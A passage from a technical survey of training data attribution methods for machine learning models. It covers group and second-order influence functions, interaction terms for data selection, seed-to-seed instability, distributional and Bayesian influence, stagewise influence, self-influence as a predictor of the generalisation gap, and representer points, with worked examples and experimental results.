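The first term is the share of the data removed, and the second is the average leverage. Group influence can therefore underestimate the effect of even a small group if the model has many weights relative to its number of training examples. The Newton step's relative error is about √(kd)/N, which is much smaller when k is far below d. The proofs require both k and d to be well below √N, where all these errors are small. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar scaling for larger random groups.

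Rescaling by leverage removes the second term but not the first, so the sum is also multiplied by N/(N − k), the inverse of the share of the data that remains. In tests on synthetic data and film reviews, using both factors was about as accurate as the Newton step for random groups, while rescaling by leverage alone became less accurate by comparison as the groups grew. In the three-number example, the new factor is 3. By itself it corrects the original prediction from 1 to 3, but applied to the rescaled sum of 1.5 it gives 4.5, which is too high. The two factors overlap when there are only three examples, but this overlap disappears in large datasets.

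### Second-order estimates

Both kinds of rescaling keep the estimate additive for groups of a fixed size. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, gave up additivity to follow the network's weights more closely. As the group's weight in the objective falls to zero, they raise the weight of the other examples to keep the total constant. They approximate the path of the minimum by a parabola instead of a straight line. The first-order term is the group influence divided by 1 − p, where p is the group's share of the data. The second-order term depends on the difference between the group's average curvature and that of the whole dataset.

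When 1 and 2 are removed, the group has the same average curvature as the dataset, so the second-order term is zero and the first-order term gives the exact rise of 3. For the two points on the line, the curvatures differ. The first-order term is still zero, but the second-order term predicts that the slope rises by 0.17, which is the right direction but only a third of the actual change.

When half the training data was removed in logistic regression on handwritten digits, the second-order estimate improved the correlation with the actual effects by over 55% compared with the first-order estimate. But Basu and colleagues found that in deep networks, neither version gave good estimates across different groups.

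Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, instead added a second-order term for the target. Write uᵢ for H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂), which is N times the predicted change in the weights when example i goes, and u_S for the sum of these over the group. With H_f for the Hessian of the target, their estimate of the effect of removing the group is

(1/N)·∇f(θ̂)ᵀu_S + (1/2N²)·u_SᵀH_f u_S

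The first term is the usual group influence. The second, which they call the interaction term, is 1/(2N²) times a sum over all pairs of examples in the group, including each example paired with itself. Each pair contributes

κ(i, j) = uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ

If the target curves upwards in every direction, κ is positive when the two examples move the weights in similar ways and negative when they move them in opposite ways, with similarity measured using the target's curvature. Adding examples instead of removing them changes the sign of the first term but not of the interaction term. Adding two similar helpful examples therefore lowers the loss by less than the sum of their scores suggests.

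The interaction term doesn't change the predicted movement of the weights. In the earlier example of removing 1 and 2, the first term predicts that the loss on a query of 2 will rise by 1, and the interaction term adds 0.5. The total of 1.5 would be correct if θ moved by 1, as predicted, but θ moves by 3 and the loss rises by 7.5. For a query of 6, the first term predicts that the loss will fall by 3, and the interaction term reduces this to 2.5, although the true fall is 4.5. A second-order term can therefore make an estimate worse if the predicted movement of the weights is still wrong.

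For logistic regression with two classes, the pairwise term has an exact form. Let σᵢ be the predicted probability that example i belongs to class 1, and yᵢ its label, 0 or 1. Heo and colleagues show that

κ(i, j) = (σᵢ − yᵢ)(σⱼ − yⱼ)·xᵢᵀM xⱼ

where M is H⁻¹H_f H⁻¹ and the last factor measures how similar the two examples' features are. The residual σ − y is negative for every example labelled 1 and positive for every example labelled 0. If the features are similar, the whole product is positive for two examples with the same label and negative for two with different labels. For instance, two similar examples with predicted probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 have residuals of −0.2 and −0.3 if both have the label 1, and their product is +0.06. If the second has the label 0, its residual is +0.7 and the product is −0.14.

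Two similar examples are thus redundant if they share a label, since the second mostly repeats the first, and complementary if they don't, since together they show where the boundary between the classes lies. Heo and colleagues derive the same structure for deep classifiers, with gradients of the network's outputs in place of the features. The pairs of classes with the lowest average κ contained images that looked alike but had different labels, as might be expected near a boundary, and the average was highest within a single class.

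### Rank correlations on similar groups

Heo and colleagues tested their estimator on six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression on MNIST; small fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and two regression datasets; and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. They formed each group, usually of 400 examples, from a random training example and its nearest neighbours, judged by the model's outputs. For each of 50 groups per combination, they retrained the model from scratch without that group and measured the change in average test loss.

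The rank correlation for ordinary group influence ranged from strong on MNIST to almost zero in the harder settings. Adding the interaction term raised the correlation by up to 0.67 and gave the highest correlation in all six settings. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as ordinary group influence. The second-order method of Basu and colleagues was unstable, and adding its term to the new estimator either barely changed the correlation or made it much worse. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the path of the minimum, which may not be smooth in a non-convex network. The target's own curvature does not depend on that path.

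The choice of target probably explains part of the large gain. At the end of successful training, the average test loss has a small gradient because the weights nearly minimise a similar quantity, the average training loss. The first-order term then explains little of the change in test loss, most of which comes from curvature. The loss on one misclassified image usually has a much larger gradient, so the interaction term may matter less for that target.

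### Selecting data for Llama

Redundancy matters in practice to anyone who selects training data by taking the highest-scoring examples. In a test on pools of 5,000 images, Heo and colleagues found that small sets chosen by ordinary influence scores came from only a few classes. Networks trained on these sets did worse than networks trained on random ones.

Their alternative selects examples one at a time. Each candidate's score for lowering the target loss includes a penalty for its interaction with the examples already selected, so a near-copy of an earlier choice scores lower. They used this procedure to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, from about 270,000 instructions with answers. For each of seven tasks, they selected 13,534 examples, or 5% of the pool, and fine-tuned the original model on them. The table gives the results as percentages,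 averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Random choice | Highest influence scores | With interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 52.7 |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 30.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
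| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Average | 63.0 | 57.3 | 66.9 |

Ordinary influence did worse than random choice on six of the seven tasks, though the differences on PIQA and ECQA were small. The interaction term beat random choice on all seven and was the best method on five. On arithmetic, two methods that look for text similar to the task did better than the interaction term, at about 58%.

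The last two columns use the same model, gradients and approximations, so the interaction term accounts for the difference between them. An example can be as useful as its influence score suggests and still add almost nothing to a selection that already contains similar ones, so the experiment does not show that the selected examples' individual scores were wrong. A better selection also does not establish that the new estimates predict retraining accurately, because a rough penalty for similarity could make the selection more varied too.

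### What a sum near zero can hide

A group influence near zero may mean that none of the members matters, or that large positive and negative scores cancel. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) describe the difference geometrically. For each member of a group of m examples, they calculate where the weights would go, to first order, if the group consisted of m copies of that member. The usual estimate for the group is the average of these m points. Their spread, which the average doesn't show, is the group's Bregman information. For a single target, this is half the variance of the members' scores, up to a scale factor. Ignoring that factor, the Bregman information is 0 for ten scores of 0 and 0.5 for five pairs of +1 and −1, although both groups sum to 0.

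Choi and colleagues then split the group into clusters of members with similar effects. The clusters' contributions still add up to the original estimate, so the split alone does not make the estimate more accurate, but it can reveal clusters with opposing effects. In one group of MNIST images, two clusters had opposite effects on the test loss for several digits. Across 100 groups, the effects of each group's two clusters on the loss for the ten digits were typically almost unrelated, with a median cosine similarity of −0.03.

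A sum of zero can be correct even when the scores are widely spread. If the data are 1, 3, 3 and 5, removing 1 and 5 leaves the mean at 3, as the cancelling scores predict. The scores of the two points on the line also cancel, but removing those points raises the slope by 0.5. On a quadratic objective, removing a group leaves every weight unchanged if the group's gradients cancel, but the target can still change if only the gradients' effects on it cancel. In experiments with three models, Choi and colleagues found that groups with a wider spread of scores tended to have larger errors. They treat this as an empirical association because the spread does not bound the error.

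The improved estimate keeps the direction in which each cluster moves the weights but recalculates how far to go in each direction. This calculation accounts for the curvature lost when the group is removed, so it approximates a Newton step using only a few directions. With one cluster it can only lengthen or shorten the original movement, but with two it can also change the direction. Using two clusters instead of one raised the median R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, from 0.891 to 0.945 for logistic regression on the dog-and-fish photographs and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a ResNet-9. On MNIST it rose from 0.993 to 0.995.

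These figures measure agreement with the PBRF rather than with retraining. A high R² therefore shows that the method corrects errors of linear approximation around the trained model, but it doesn't show that the method predicts what training on the original objective without the group would have produced. The groups were also random samples of the training set, so the results don't show how well the correction works for a complete family of near-duplicates.

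## Repeating the training run with other seeds and at other stages

Influence scores for single examples in deep networks often change when researchers repeat training on the same objective and data with another seed or data order. Scores averaged over many runs are more stable, and so are patterns across whole families of data.

### Noise between runs

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treated the trained weights as random, which makes the influence scores random too. Noise from the initial weights and the make-up of the batches was often larger than the influence of a single training example. For a few pairs of training and test examples, the influence did not depend on this noise, and the researchers advise trusting the scores only for such pairs.

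A very small change in the data order can change a score. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on part of MNIST in two orders that differed only in the positions of the first two images of the digit 1. One of these images had a high score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn also gave inconsistent sets of influential images across several seeds.

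Averaging over seeds removes much of this noise, as it did in the leave-one-out tests. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* tested a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, and the correlation between predicted and actual mean effects approached 0.9 with hundreds of seeds. The original and retrained models used independently chosen seeds, so this result did not depend on matching each pair of runs.

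An average over runs can still omit information that the person training the model needs. Panda and colleagues describe two harmful examples. Deleting the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing, so the average gain is 0.1 points for both. Someone who will train only once should delete the first, but someone who will train many models and keep the best should delete the second.

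Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily one could tell, from the results, whether the example was in the training data. If the results with and without the example follow normal distributions of equal spread, this depends only on μ, the distance between the two means in standard deviations. When μ is 2, the best guess from a single run is right 84% of the time, but when μ is 0.1, it is right only 52% of the time. They prove that the combined effect of many small training steps approaches this normal case, and they estimate μ from gradients collected during one run. In their MNIST test, this score was much more consistent across seeds than the three older ones.

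### Changes in the distribution of trained models

Because training is random, the same dataset can produce many different models, some more likely than others. The goal of distributional attribution is to predict how removing an example changes this distribution. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* compares the distributions of the target's values with and without the example using the difference in their means, the difference in their variances, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values must move to turn one distribution into the other.

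Suppose a model trained on all the data gives a test case a probability of 0.5 in every run, while a model trained without one example gives 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half. Removing the example leaves the mean at 0.5, so its mean influence is zero. But the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.5, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is also 0.5, because every value moves by that amount.

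The result was similar when the researchers fitted networks to a curve with one input. The example with the largest Wasserstein influence was different from the one with the largest effect on the mean prediction. Removing it moved the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. On MNIST, the researchers used influence functions to find training images whose removal would reduce the variance without changing the mean much, and retraining without those images confirmed this.

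They also removed each of 20 random tenths of the data in turn, trained with 50 seeds each time, and ranked these subsets by their effects. For the concrete network, the rankings by change in mean and by change in variance differed by 129.7 places in total. Two random orders of 20 items would differ by 133 on average, so the rankings were almost unrelated, although noise in the variance estimates may explain part of this. The rankings by mean and by Wasserstein distance differed by only 27.4 places in total.

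The LDS measures only the mean, so a method can have a high LDS and still miss changes in spread. In the researchers' benchmarks, only exact unrolling predicted changes in variance well. The *Distributional Training Data Attribution* poster reports that pruning training data for vision transformers, a type of image network, worked better with distributional influence than with scores that held all the randomness fixed.

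### Influence functions without a unique minimum

The usual derivation of influence functions requires a single minimum, or at least an isolated one. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* replaces this requirement with assumptions about how training ends. The proof follows r, the predicted change in the weights on removing example z, through the training run. Averaged over the random batches, each step of size η updates it to

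r + η·[(1/N)·∇ℓ(z, θ) − H·r]

The first term in the bracket is the effect of leaving out the example's gradient at this step. The second term pulls the altered run back towards the original one where the objective curves upwards. Once the weights have settled, r stops changing when the two terms cancel, which gives the influence function, r = (1/N)·H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ).

In a flat direction H·r is zero, so r does not decay and keeps whatever it accumulated earlier in the run. If the example's gradient still had a component in that direction, r would grow without limit, so the theorem assumes that it has none. It also assumes that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, that the run converges quickly enough to a local minimum, and that the nonzero curvatures there are bounded away from zero. Under these assumptions, unrolling converges to the influence function plus a leftover part in the flat directions,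 which can depend on the run's history.

On the concrete data, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training. The leftover part had little effect because the target hardly changed along the flat directions.

A second theorem models the trained weights with a Boltzmann distribution, in which weights with a lower training loss are more likely. As the distribution concentrates on the lowest minima, shifting each model's weights by its own influence function becomes the best small adjustment for matching the distribution that results from removing the example. The theorem assumes that the example's loss is the same at all of these minima, so it does not cover cases where removing the example would make training favour one minimum over another.

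These results explain why influence functions can work for networks with many minima, but they do not imply that the scores pass the stability test. Each influence function describes how one trained model would change, and another seed can lead to a minimum with different gradients and a different Hessian. Estimating the change in the whole distribution requires scores from many trained models.

### Covariances over nearby models

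Another approach averages over models close to the trained one and never inverts the Hessian. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, give each set of weights θ near the trained weights θₛ a probability proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²)

Weights are more likely if they have a low training loss and lie close to θₛ, and γ sets how strongly distance counts. Giving example z more weight makes models with a high loss on z less likely. If those models also tend to have a high value of the target f, the average of f falls. The slope of this average is exactly

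−Cov(ℓ(z, θ), f(θ))

where Cov is the covariance over the distribution. This is the Bayesian influence function. To first order, removing z has the opposite effect and changes the average of f by the plain covariance. If f is the loss on a query, a training example helps when its loss and the query's loss rise and fall together across the nearby models.

For the data 1, 2 and 6 with γ = 0, θ follows a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1/3. The covariances of the three losses with θ are 2/3, 1/3 and −1, which equal the influence scores computed from the Hessian. Kreer and colleagues show that the two agree to leading order whenever the Hessian is invertible, and that a positive γ acts as damping.

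The two methods give different results when the curvature is zero. Suppose the sum of all the losses is θ⁴, and one example contributes θ to it. The minimum is at zero, where the Hessian is also zero, so the influence function is undefined. Adding damping of 0.001 to the Hessian gives a predicted change in θ of 1,000 when the example is removed, and halving the damping doubles the prediction. The covariance over the distribution exp(−θ⁴) is about 0.34. Removing the example actually moves the minimum to 0.63. The covariance is finite because it also depends on the loss away from the minimum, where the loss rises.

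For a real network, Kreer and colleagues sample nearby models by taking gradient steps with added noise and a pull back towards θₛ. They record the loss on every training example and query at each sampled model, then calculate the covariances. On CIFAR-10, their method's LDS was about the same as that of EK-FAC, an influence function with an approximate Hessian, and higher than that of TRAK and gradient similarity. When they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small language model, EK-FAC did better, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. On much larger Pythia models, their method ran up to about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, but the comparison used only 400 training sequences and 18 queries.

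The definition of the score includes the strength of the pull γ and the amount of noise, and Kreer and colleagues say that good values for them are not yet well understood. The sampled models also surround one trained network, and another seed may lead to a different region. Averaging over neighbours therefore solves the singular Hessian problem, but the score still depends on the training run.

### Influence that changes during training

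Because the covariance does not require a minimum, researchers can calculate it at any point in training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used it to study how influence changes as a network learns. They predicted that the changes would be largest when the network passes from one way of solving a task to another. Near such a transition, the distribution of likely models has two clusters, U and V, with probabilities π and 1 − π. The covariance between the losses on two examples is then the average covariance within the clusters plus

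π(1 − π)·(difference in the first loss between U and V)·(difference in the second loss between U and V)

Suppose moving from U to V lowers the loss on one example by 1 and raises it on the other by 2. If the clusters are equally likely, the extra term is −0.5. If one cluster has a probability of 90%, the term is −0.18. The term is largest in magnitude halfway through the transition and can outweigh a positive covariance within the clusters, in which case an example that was helpful becomes harmful for a while.

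Lee and colleagues measured influence at different stages of training in a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds. At the first stage, training on a dog helped it learn about a sparrow, since both are animals. At the next stage, training on the dog interfered with learning about the sparrow, because the network now had to tell them apart. Retraining without the dog gave the same pattern over time. Leaving an example out for a short period did the most damage when its influence was at its peak.

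In Pythia language models, training on opening brackets and similar delimiters at first helped the model learn closing ones, and vice versa, but this influence became harmful as the model learned to tell them apart. Lee and colleagues also gave more weight to certain patterns while a small language model learned induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Giving more weight to patterns of this kind sped up learning much more when the relevant circuit was starting to form than at an earlier stage.

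A score that adds up an example's effects over a whole training run can be near zero because the example helped at one stage and did about as much harm at another. The total can still be right as a prediction of the final model, but it doesn't show what the example did at each stage.

How much of an example's influence lasts also depends on when the model sees it. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) found that data from the very start of training later lost much of its influence. Data from the early-to-middle part of training ended up with less influence than either the earliest or the later data, because subsequent steps had shrunk its effect. J gives all of these examples the same weight.

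### Scoring an arithmetic skill as it forms

*MathaMAGICal* tested both problems, change between runs and change during training, in language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. The models had 86 million or 152 million weights. In the main 152M run, half the training text came from the web and half consisted of synthetic arithmetic, in equal shares of four families:

- Worked examples state a problem and write out each intermediate result.
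- Primitive facts are separate single operations, such as 88 × 2 = 176.
- Verbal procedures describe the steps in words.
- Code traces write the steps as lines of a program.

The models saw multiplication followed by addition, but never addition followed by multiplication. The test had 200 problems in that unseen order. The 152M model learned to solve all 200, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

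The researchers used MAGIC to score blocks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) by their effect on the loss on unseen problems. The calculation broke down over the 86M model's full run of 30,518 steps because the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as it passed backwards through training. At 0.5%, it would grow almost 150-fold every 1,000 steps. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent or otherwise undefined.

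Limiting the metagradient's size at each step made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure comes from 12 retrained subsets, so it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. These results rule out the near-perfect predictions that MAGIC achieved in Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments, but the scores may still contain some information.

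Scores for short stretches of training were much better. The researchers started from saved checkpoints of the 152M model, trained for 100 more steps on new blocks, and scored only those steps. To check the scores, they repeated each stretch 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the blocks.

| Stage at the start of the window | Problems solved, out of 200 | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 | 0.99 |
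| Skill appearing | 17 | 0.86 |
| Skill forming | 89 | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 174 | 0.99 |

Plain gradient similarity reached only 0.21 and 0.13 on the two 152M windows where the researchers tried it. In the 86M model, with 256 blocks per step, MAGIC's LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100-step windows, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. LDS was also lower with smaller batches, but those windows had more steps, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of batch size from that of step count.

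### Single blocks and families of data

Scores that were accurate for one run did not carry over to other runs. Four windows of the 86M model used identical blocks and differed only in batch size, optimiser or a damping constant inside the optimiser. The rank correlations between their block scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Between seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Inaccurate scores cannot explain all of this disagreement, because windows with large batches and windows with a different optimiser, Muon, both had an LDS above 0.8, yet their rankings correlated at 0.01.

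Averaging scores over many runs could in principle recover a stable ranking. Suppose each block's score is a stable part plus independent noise from the run. If scores from two runs correlate at 0.08, the averages from two separate sets of about 46 runs would correlate at 0.8. If they correlate at 0.01, each set would need about 400 runs. With correlations this low, a single run's list of the most influential blocks is almost entirely specific to that run.

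Patterns across the four families and the web text did recur. For the window where the skill appeared, the table gives each group's share of the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks, divided by its share of all blocks. Chance would produce a value of 1. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers deleted 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, trained on the rest eight times over, and repeated this with three seeds.

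| Data | Most helpful 5% | Most harmful 5% | Problems solved after deletion, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples are over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks because their scores are widely spread around a mean near zero. If two equally large families had normally distributed scores with a mean of zero and standard deviations of 3 and 1, the first would fill almost all of the top and bottom 5% of scores without being more helpful or more harmful on average. Most web text barely changes the loss on arithmetic problems, while a worked example changes it strongly, in a direction that depends on the block and the moment in training.

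A mean near zero is also weak evidence about what the model would lose without the whole family. Removing one block of worked examples leaves thousands of similar ones, and the effect of removing many redundant examples together is not the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Deleting all the worked examples left the model unable to solve any test problem with any of the three seeds.

Part of that collapse may come from losing the test's format more than from losing arithmetic, because worked examples are the only family written in that format. The models depended heavily on format. In another evaluation, they solved up to 99% of problems in a familiar notation but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English. Primitive facts are better evidence of an effect on arithmetic itself, because they share neither the test's format nor its chained operations, and the models still solved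 22 fewer problems when these facts were deleted than when random blocks were. The differences for code traces and verbal procedures were not statistically significant. Deleting web text may have improved results because it raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%.

In the table, the four arithmetic families rank in the same order by helpful share and by how much harm deleting them does. With four families, this would happen by chance one time in 24. The shares also changed with the stage of training. Worked examples were most over-represented before the skill appeared, at 2.83, and primitive facts while it was forming, at 2.40. Once the skill was present, all the groups were closer to 1.

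Most window settings used only one seed, and all four 152M windows came from the same parent run. The study also covers only one kind of synthetic arithmetic and one test format, so the evidence that family patterns are stable is weaker than the evidence that block rankings are unstable.

Rankings of single items can be more stable than this. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models that learn to make predictions from tables by training on synthetic tasks. Across seeds and checkpoints, rankings of single tasks by influence had a stability score of 0.85, which rose to 0.91 when the researchers grouped the tasks by the mechanism that generated them. TRAK's score rose from 0.78 to 0.84. These gains were modest because the single rankings were already fairly stable. Even similarity between the model's internal representations, which uses neither gradients nor the Hessian, had a stability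 score of 0.70. Stable methods could still differ from one another in which tasks they ranked as important.

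## Adding up the scores over the whole dataset

The ranking of single examples by influence score can change completely from one training run to the next, but the sum of the scores over all examples may still match a quantity that researchers can measure separately. At the minimum of a convex objective, influence scores add up to zero if there is no regulariser, and the average self-influence approximates the generalisation gap. Neither result is guaranteed for neural networks, so researchers have tested the link to the gap directly and designed scores whose sums are exact by construction.

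### Total self-influence in trained networks

The trace in Takeuchi's criterion, Tr(H⁻¹C), is the sum of the self-influences of all the training examples. Naganuma and colleagues argue that it should predict the gap for networks wide enough to behave like linear models. Write g(x, θ) for a network's output on input x. Near the initial weights θ₀, the output is roughly a straight-line function of the weights:

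g(x, θ) ≈ g(x, θ₀) + ∇g(x, θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data, so this linear approximation stays accurate throughout training. Training with squared error is then a linear regression whose features are the gradients at θ₀. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, after the table of dot products between the examples' gradients, which hardly changes during training. In narrower networks, the weights move far enough to change the gradients, and the approximation is no longer accurate.

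The theoretical argument has a gap because it requires a unique minimum, and a linear model with more weights than examples has infinitely many. The equations for the NTK regime determine which minimum gradient descent reaches from θ₀, but this is a weaker property than uniqueness, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

Naganuma and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks across 15 combinations of 12 architectures and four datasets. Within each combination, they varied settings such as the learning rate and momentum, then compared the estimated trace with the gap across the resulting networks. Computing the exact trace for even an eight-layer ResNet would take over 200 terabytes of memory, so for large networks they used estimates that are easier to compute. The table gives rank correlations for the easiest, Tr(C)/Tr(F), where F is a matrix used in place of the Hessian.

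| Network and data | Weights per training example | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | −0.63 |
| Three layers with shortcut connections, shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | −0.19 |
| The same, but much wider | 13.9 | 0.83 |
| Three purely linear layers, shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| The same, with 5% of the data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Six layers, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.88 |
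| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.90 |

The correlation was strong for networks with many weights per example and weak or negative for most of the small ones. Widening one network and cutting the data for another both raised the correlation, so differences between architectures do not explain the whole pattern. The three-layer network without shortcuts still had a correlation of −0.62 with the inverse matrix computed exactly, so approximating that matrix is not the only reason for the failures either.

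However, the number of weights per example is only a rough guide to whether a network is in the NTK regime, as Naganuma and colleagues acknowledge. They did not measure how much the gradients changed during training. They also left out batch normalisation and data augmentation, which most modern image networks use.

The ratio of the two traces is also a poor substitute for total self-influence. Suppose the objective has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the average squared gradient is 0.01 in both. The exact trace is 1.01, almost all of it from the flatter direction, while the ratio is about 0.02. The strong correlations for large networks therefore support a measure of gradient size relative to curvature, but they don't test whether H⁻¹ weights the directions correctly.

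Another complication is that the researchers calculated the trace from validation data. A network that does badly on new data tends to have large gradients there, and this alone could produce a correlation with the gap. But they found that the size of the gradients alone, Tr(C), did not correlate with the gap in the large settings, which is evidence against this explanation.

Twelve of the 15 combinations used no weight decay, so all the networks in each of those combinations had the same training objective and data. The differences in their gaps came from the training algorithm. A high correlation in these settings means the trace tracks how a particular run turned out, which the objective alone does not determine.

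Outside the NTK regime, Naganuma and colleagues consider another criterion, WAIC, more appropriate in theory. Its correction adds up the variance of each training example's loss over a distribution of likely models. This sum is also total self-influence, but it uses the covariance-based score instead of the Hessian-based one, since the covariance of a loss with itself is its variance. For the data 1, 2 and 6, the average is 1.61 with the covariance-based score and 1.56 with the Hessian-based one. The WAIC correction doesn't require an inverse Hessian, but sampling enough models takes too much computation for large networks.

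### Self-influence along the training path

The usual self-influence formula can also fail on a convex objective if training stops early. Suppose the three-number model starts at θ = 0, takes very small steps and stops at 1.90 instead of 3. The expected gap then falls from 2.33 at the minimum to about 1.47, because the fitted value depends less on the data. But the average self-influence from the usual formula rises from 1.56 to 1.96.

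Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, derive a version that follows the training path. They start by replacing example zᵢ with a new draw from the same distribution and training again. If θ is the result of the original training and θ⁽ⁱ⁾ the result after the replacement, then

expected gap = (1/N) Σᵢ E[ℓ(zᵢ, θ⁽ⁱ⁾) − ℓ(zᵢ, θ)]

where E is an average over random datasets. The proof is short. The model θ⁽ⁱ⁾ never saw zᵢ, so its expected loss on zᵢ equals its expected loss on new data. The second term is the expected training loss, and the difference between the two is the gap.

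This result holds for any architecture, loss or optimiser, even if training does not reach a minimum. It requires the examples to be independent draws from one distribution, and it gives the average gap over datasets, not the gap for one particular dataset. It is similar to the identity in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, but it replaces an example instead of removing it, so the dataset still has N examples.

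Litman and Guo then write each change in loss in terms of the gradients along the two training paths. Here they assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the full dataset with infinitely small steps. The expression is exact even if the gradients change greatly during training, so it also covers networks outside the NTK regime. Calculating it exactly would take another training run for every example.

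Their estimate from a single run reduces an example's weight slightly instead of replacing it. The self-influence of example i becomes

(1/N) ∫ pᵢ(t)ᵀ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ(t)) dt

where the integral covers the whole run. At the end of training, pᵢ is the gradient of the example's own loss. Going backwards in time, the Hessian at each moment shrinks or stretches it. The result is a metagradient for very small steps, with the example serving as its own query.

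For the three-number model stopped at 1.90, this estimate averages 1.39, close to the expected gap of 1.47. At the minimum, it equals the influence function's value. Only the version with retraining is exact. The single-run estimate is a linear approximation, and Litman and Guo give a formula for what it omits.

Their experiments mostly test other consequences of the theory. In one network, the table of gradient dot products changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, far outside the NTK regime. A formula based on the training path still predicted changes in the test outputs from changes in the training outputs, with a correlation of 0.991.

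They also turned the idea into a rule for single training steps. Part of the apparent benefit of a step comes from each example lowering its own loss, which does not help with new data. Their rule subtracts this part and updates a weight only if

μ² > σ²/(b − 1)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the batch's gradients for that weight, and b is the batch size. If one example in a batch of five has gradient 5 and the others have gradient 0, both sides equal 1 and the weight stays where it is. The step would have helped only the example that asked for it.

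The experiments used a smoother version of the rule. With it, a small transformer learning modular division reached 95% accuracy on unseen problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 with AdamW. When a language model was fine-tuned on preference data with 30% of the labels swapped, final accuracy rose from 0.566 to 0.641. These results suggest that suppressing self-influence during training is useful, but none of the experiments compared a sum of self-influences with a measured gap.

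### Representer points

Other methods divide a single prediction into parts that add up exactly. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, do this for the last layer of a network. Write W for the weights of that layer and φᵢ for the features that the earlier layers compute from example i. Suppose the objective includes a penalty λ‖W‖². Where the gradient with respect to W is zero, the penalty's pull exactly balances the examples' pull, so W is a weighted sum of the examples' features. The output for a query with features φ is then

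Σᵢ αᵢφᵢᵀφ

where αᵢ is −1/(2λN) times the slope of example i's loss with respect to its output. Each term is one example's representer value. A positive value means that the example raises the output, and a negative value means that it lowers it.

In the three-number example with the penalty ¼θ², the representer values are −0.67, 0 and 2.67, which add up to exactly the fitted value of 2. Without a penalty, the examples' gradients would sum to zero and give no formula for the weights.

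The penalty also determines the size of the parts. If it is reduced to 0.005θ², the fitted value rises to 2.97, but the representer values become −66, −32 and 101. The method uses the penalty's curvature, 2λ, where the influence function uses the Hessian of the whole objective. It therefore ignores how much the other examples limit a change in θ, and its values do not estimate the effect of removing an example.

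Many networks have no such penalty or have not reached a zero gradient. Retraining with the penalty may produce a model that behaves differently, and Yeh and colleagues warn that its representer points would then not explain the original. Instead, they refit the last layer with a penalty to reproduce the original model's outputs. For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, refitting took less than a minute, and the sums had a correlation of almost 1 with the network's outputs on both training and test images.

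Matching the outputs does not show how each example contributed to the original training, because the refitted model is trained on the original model's predictions instead of the labels. In the three-number example, the original model predicts 3 everywhere. Refitting it with the penalty ¼θ² gives 2, and each number gets a representer value of 0.67, whether its label is 1, 2 or 6. The method also treats the features as fixed, so it leaves out each example's effect on the earlier layers.

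### A separate share for the regulariser

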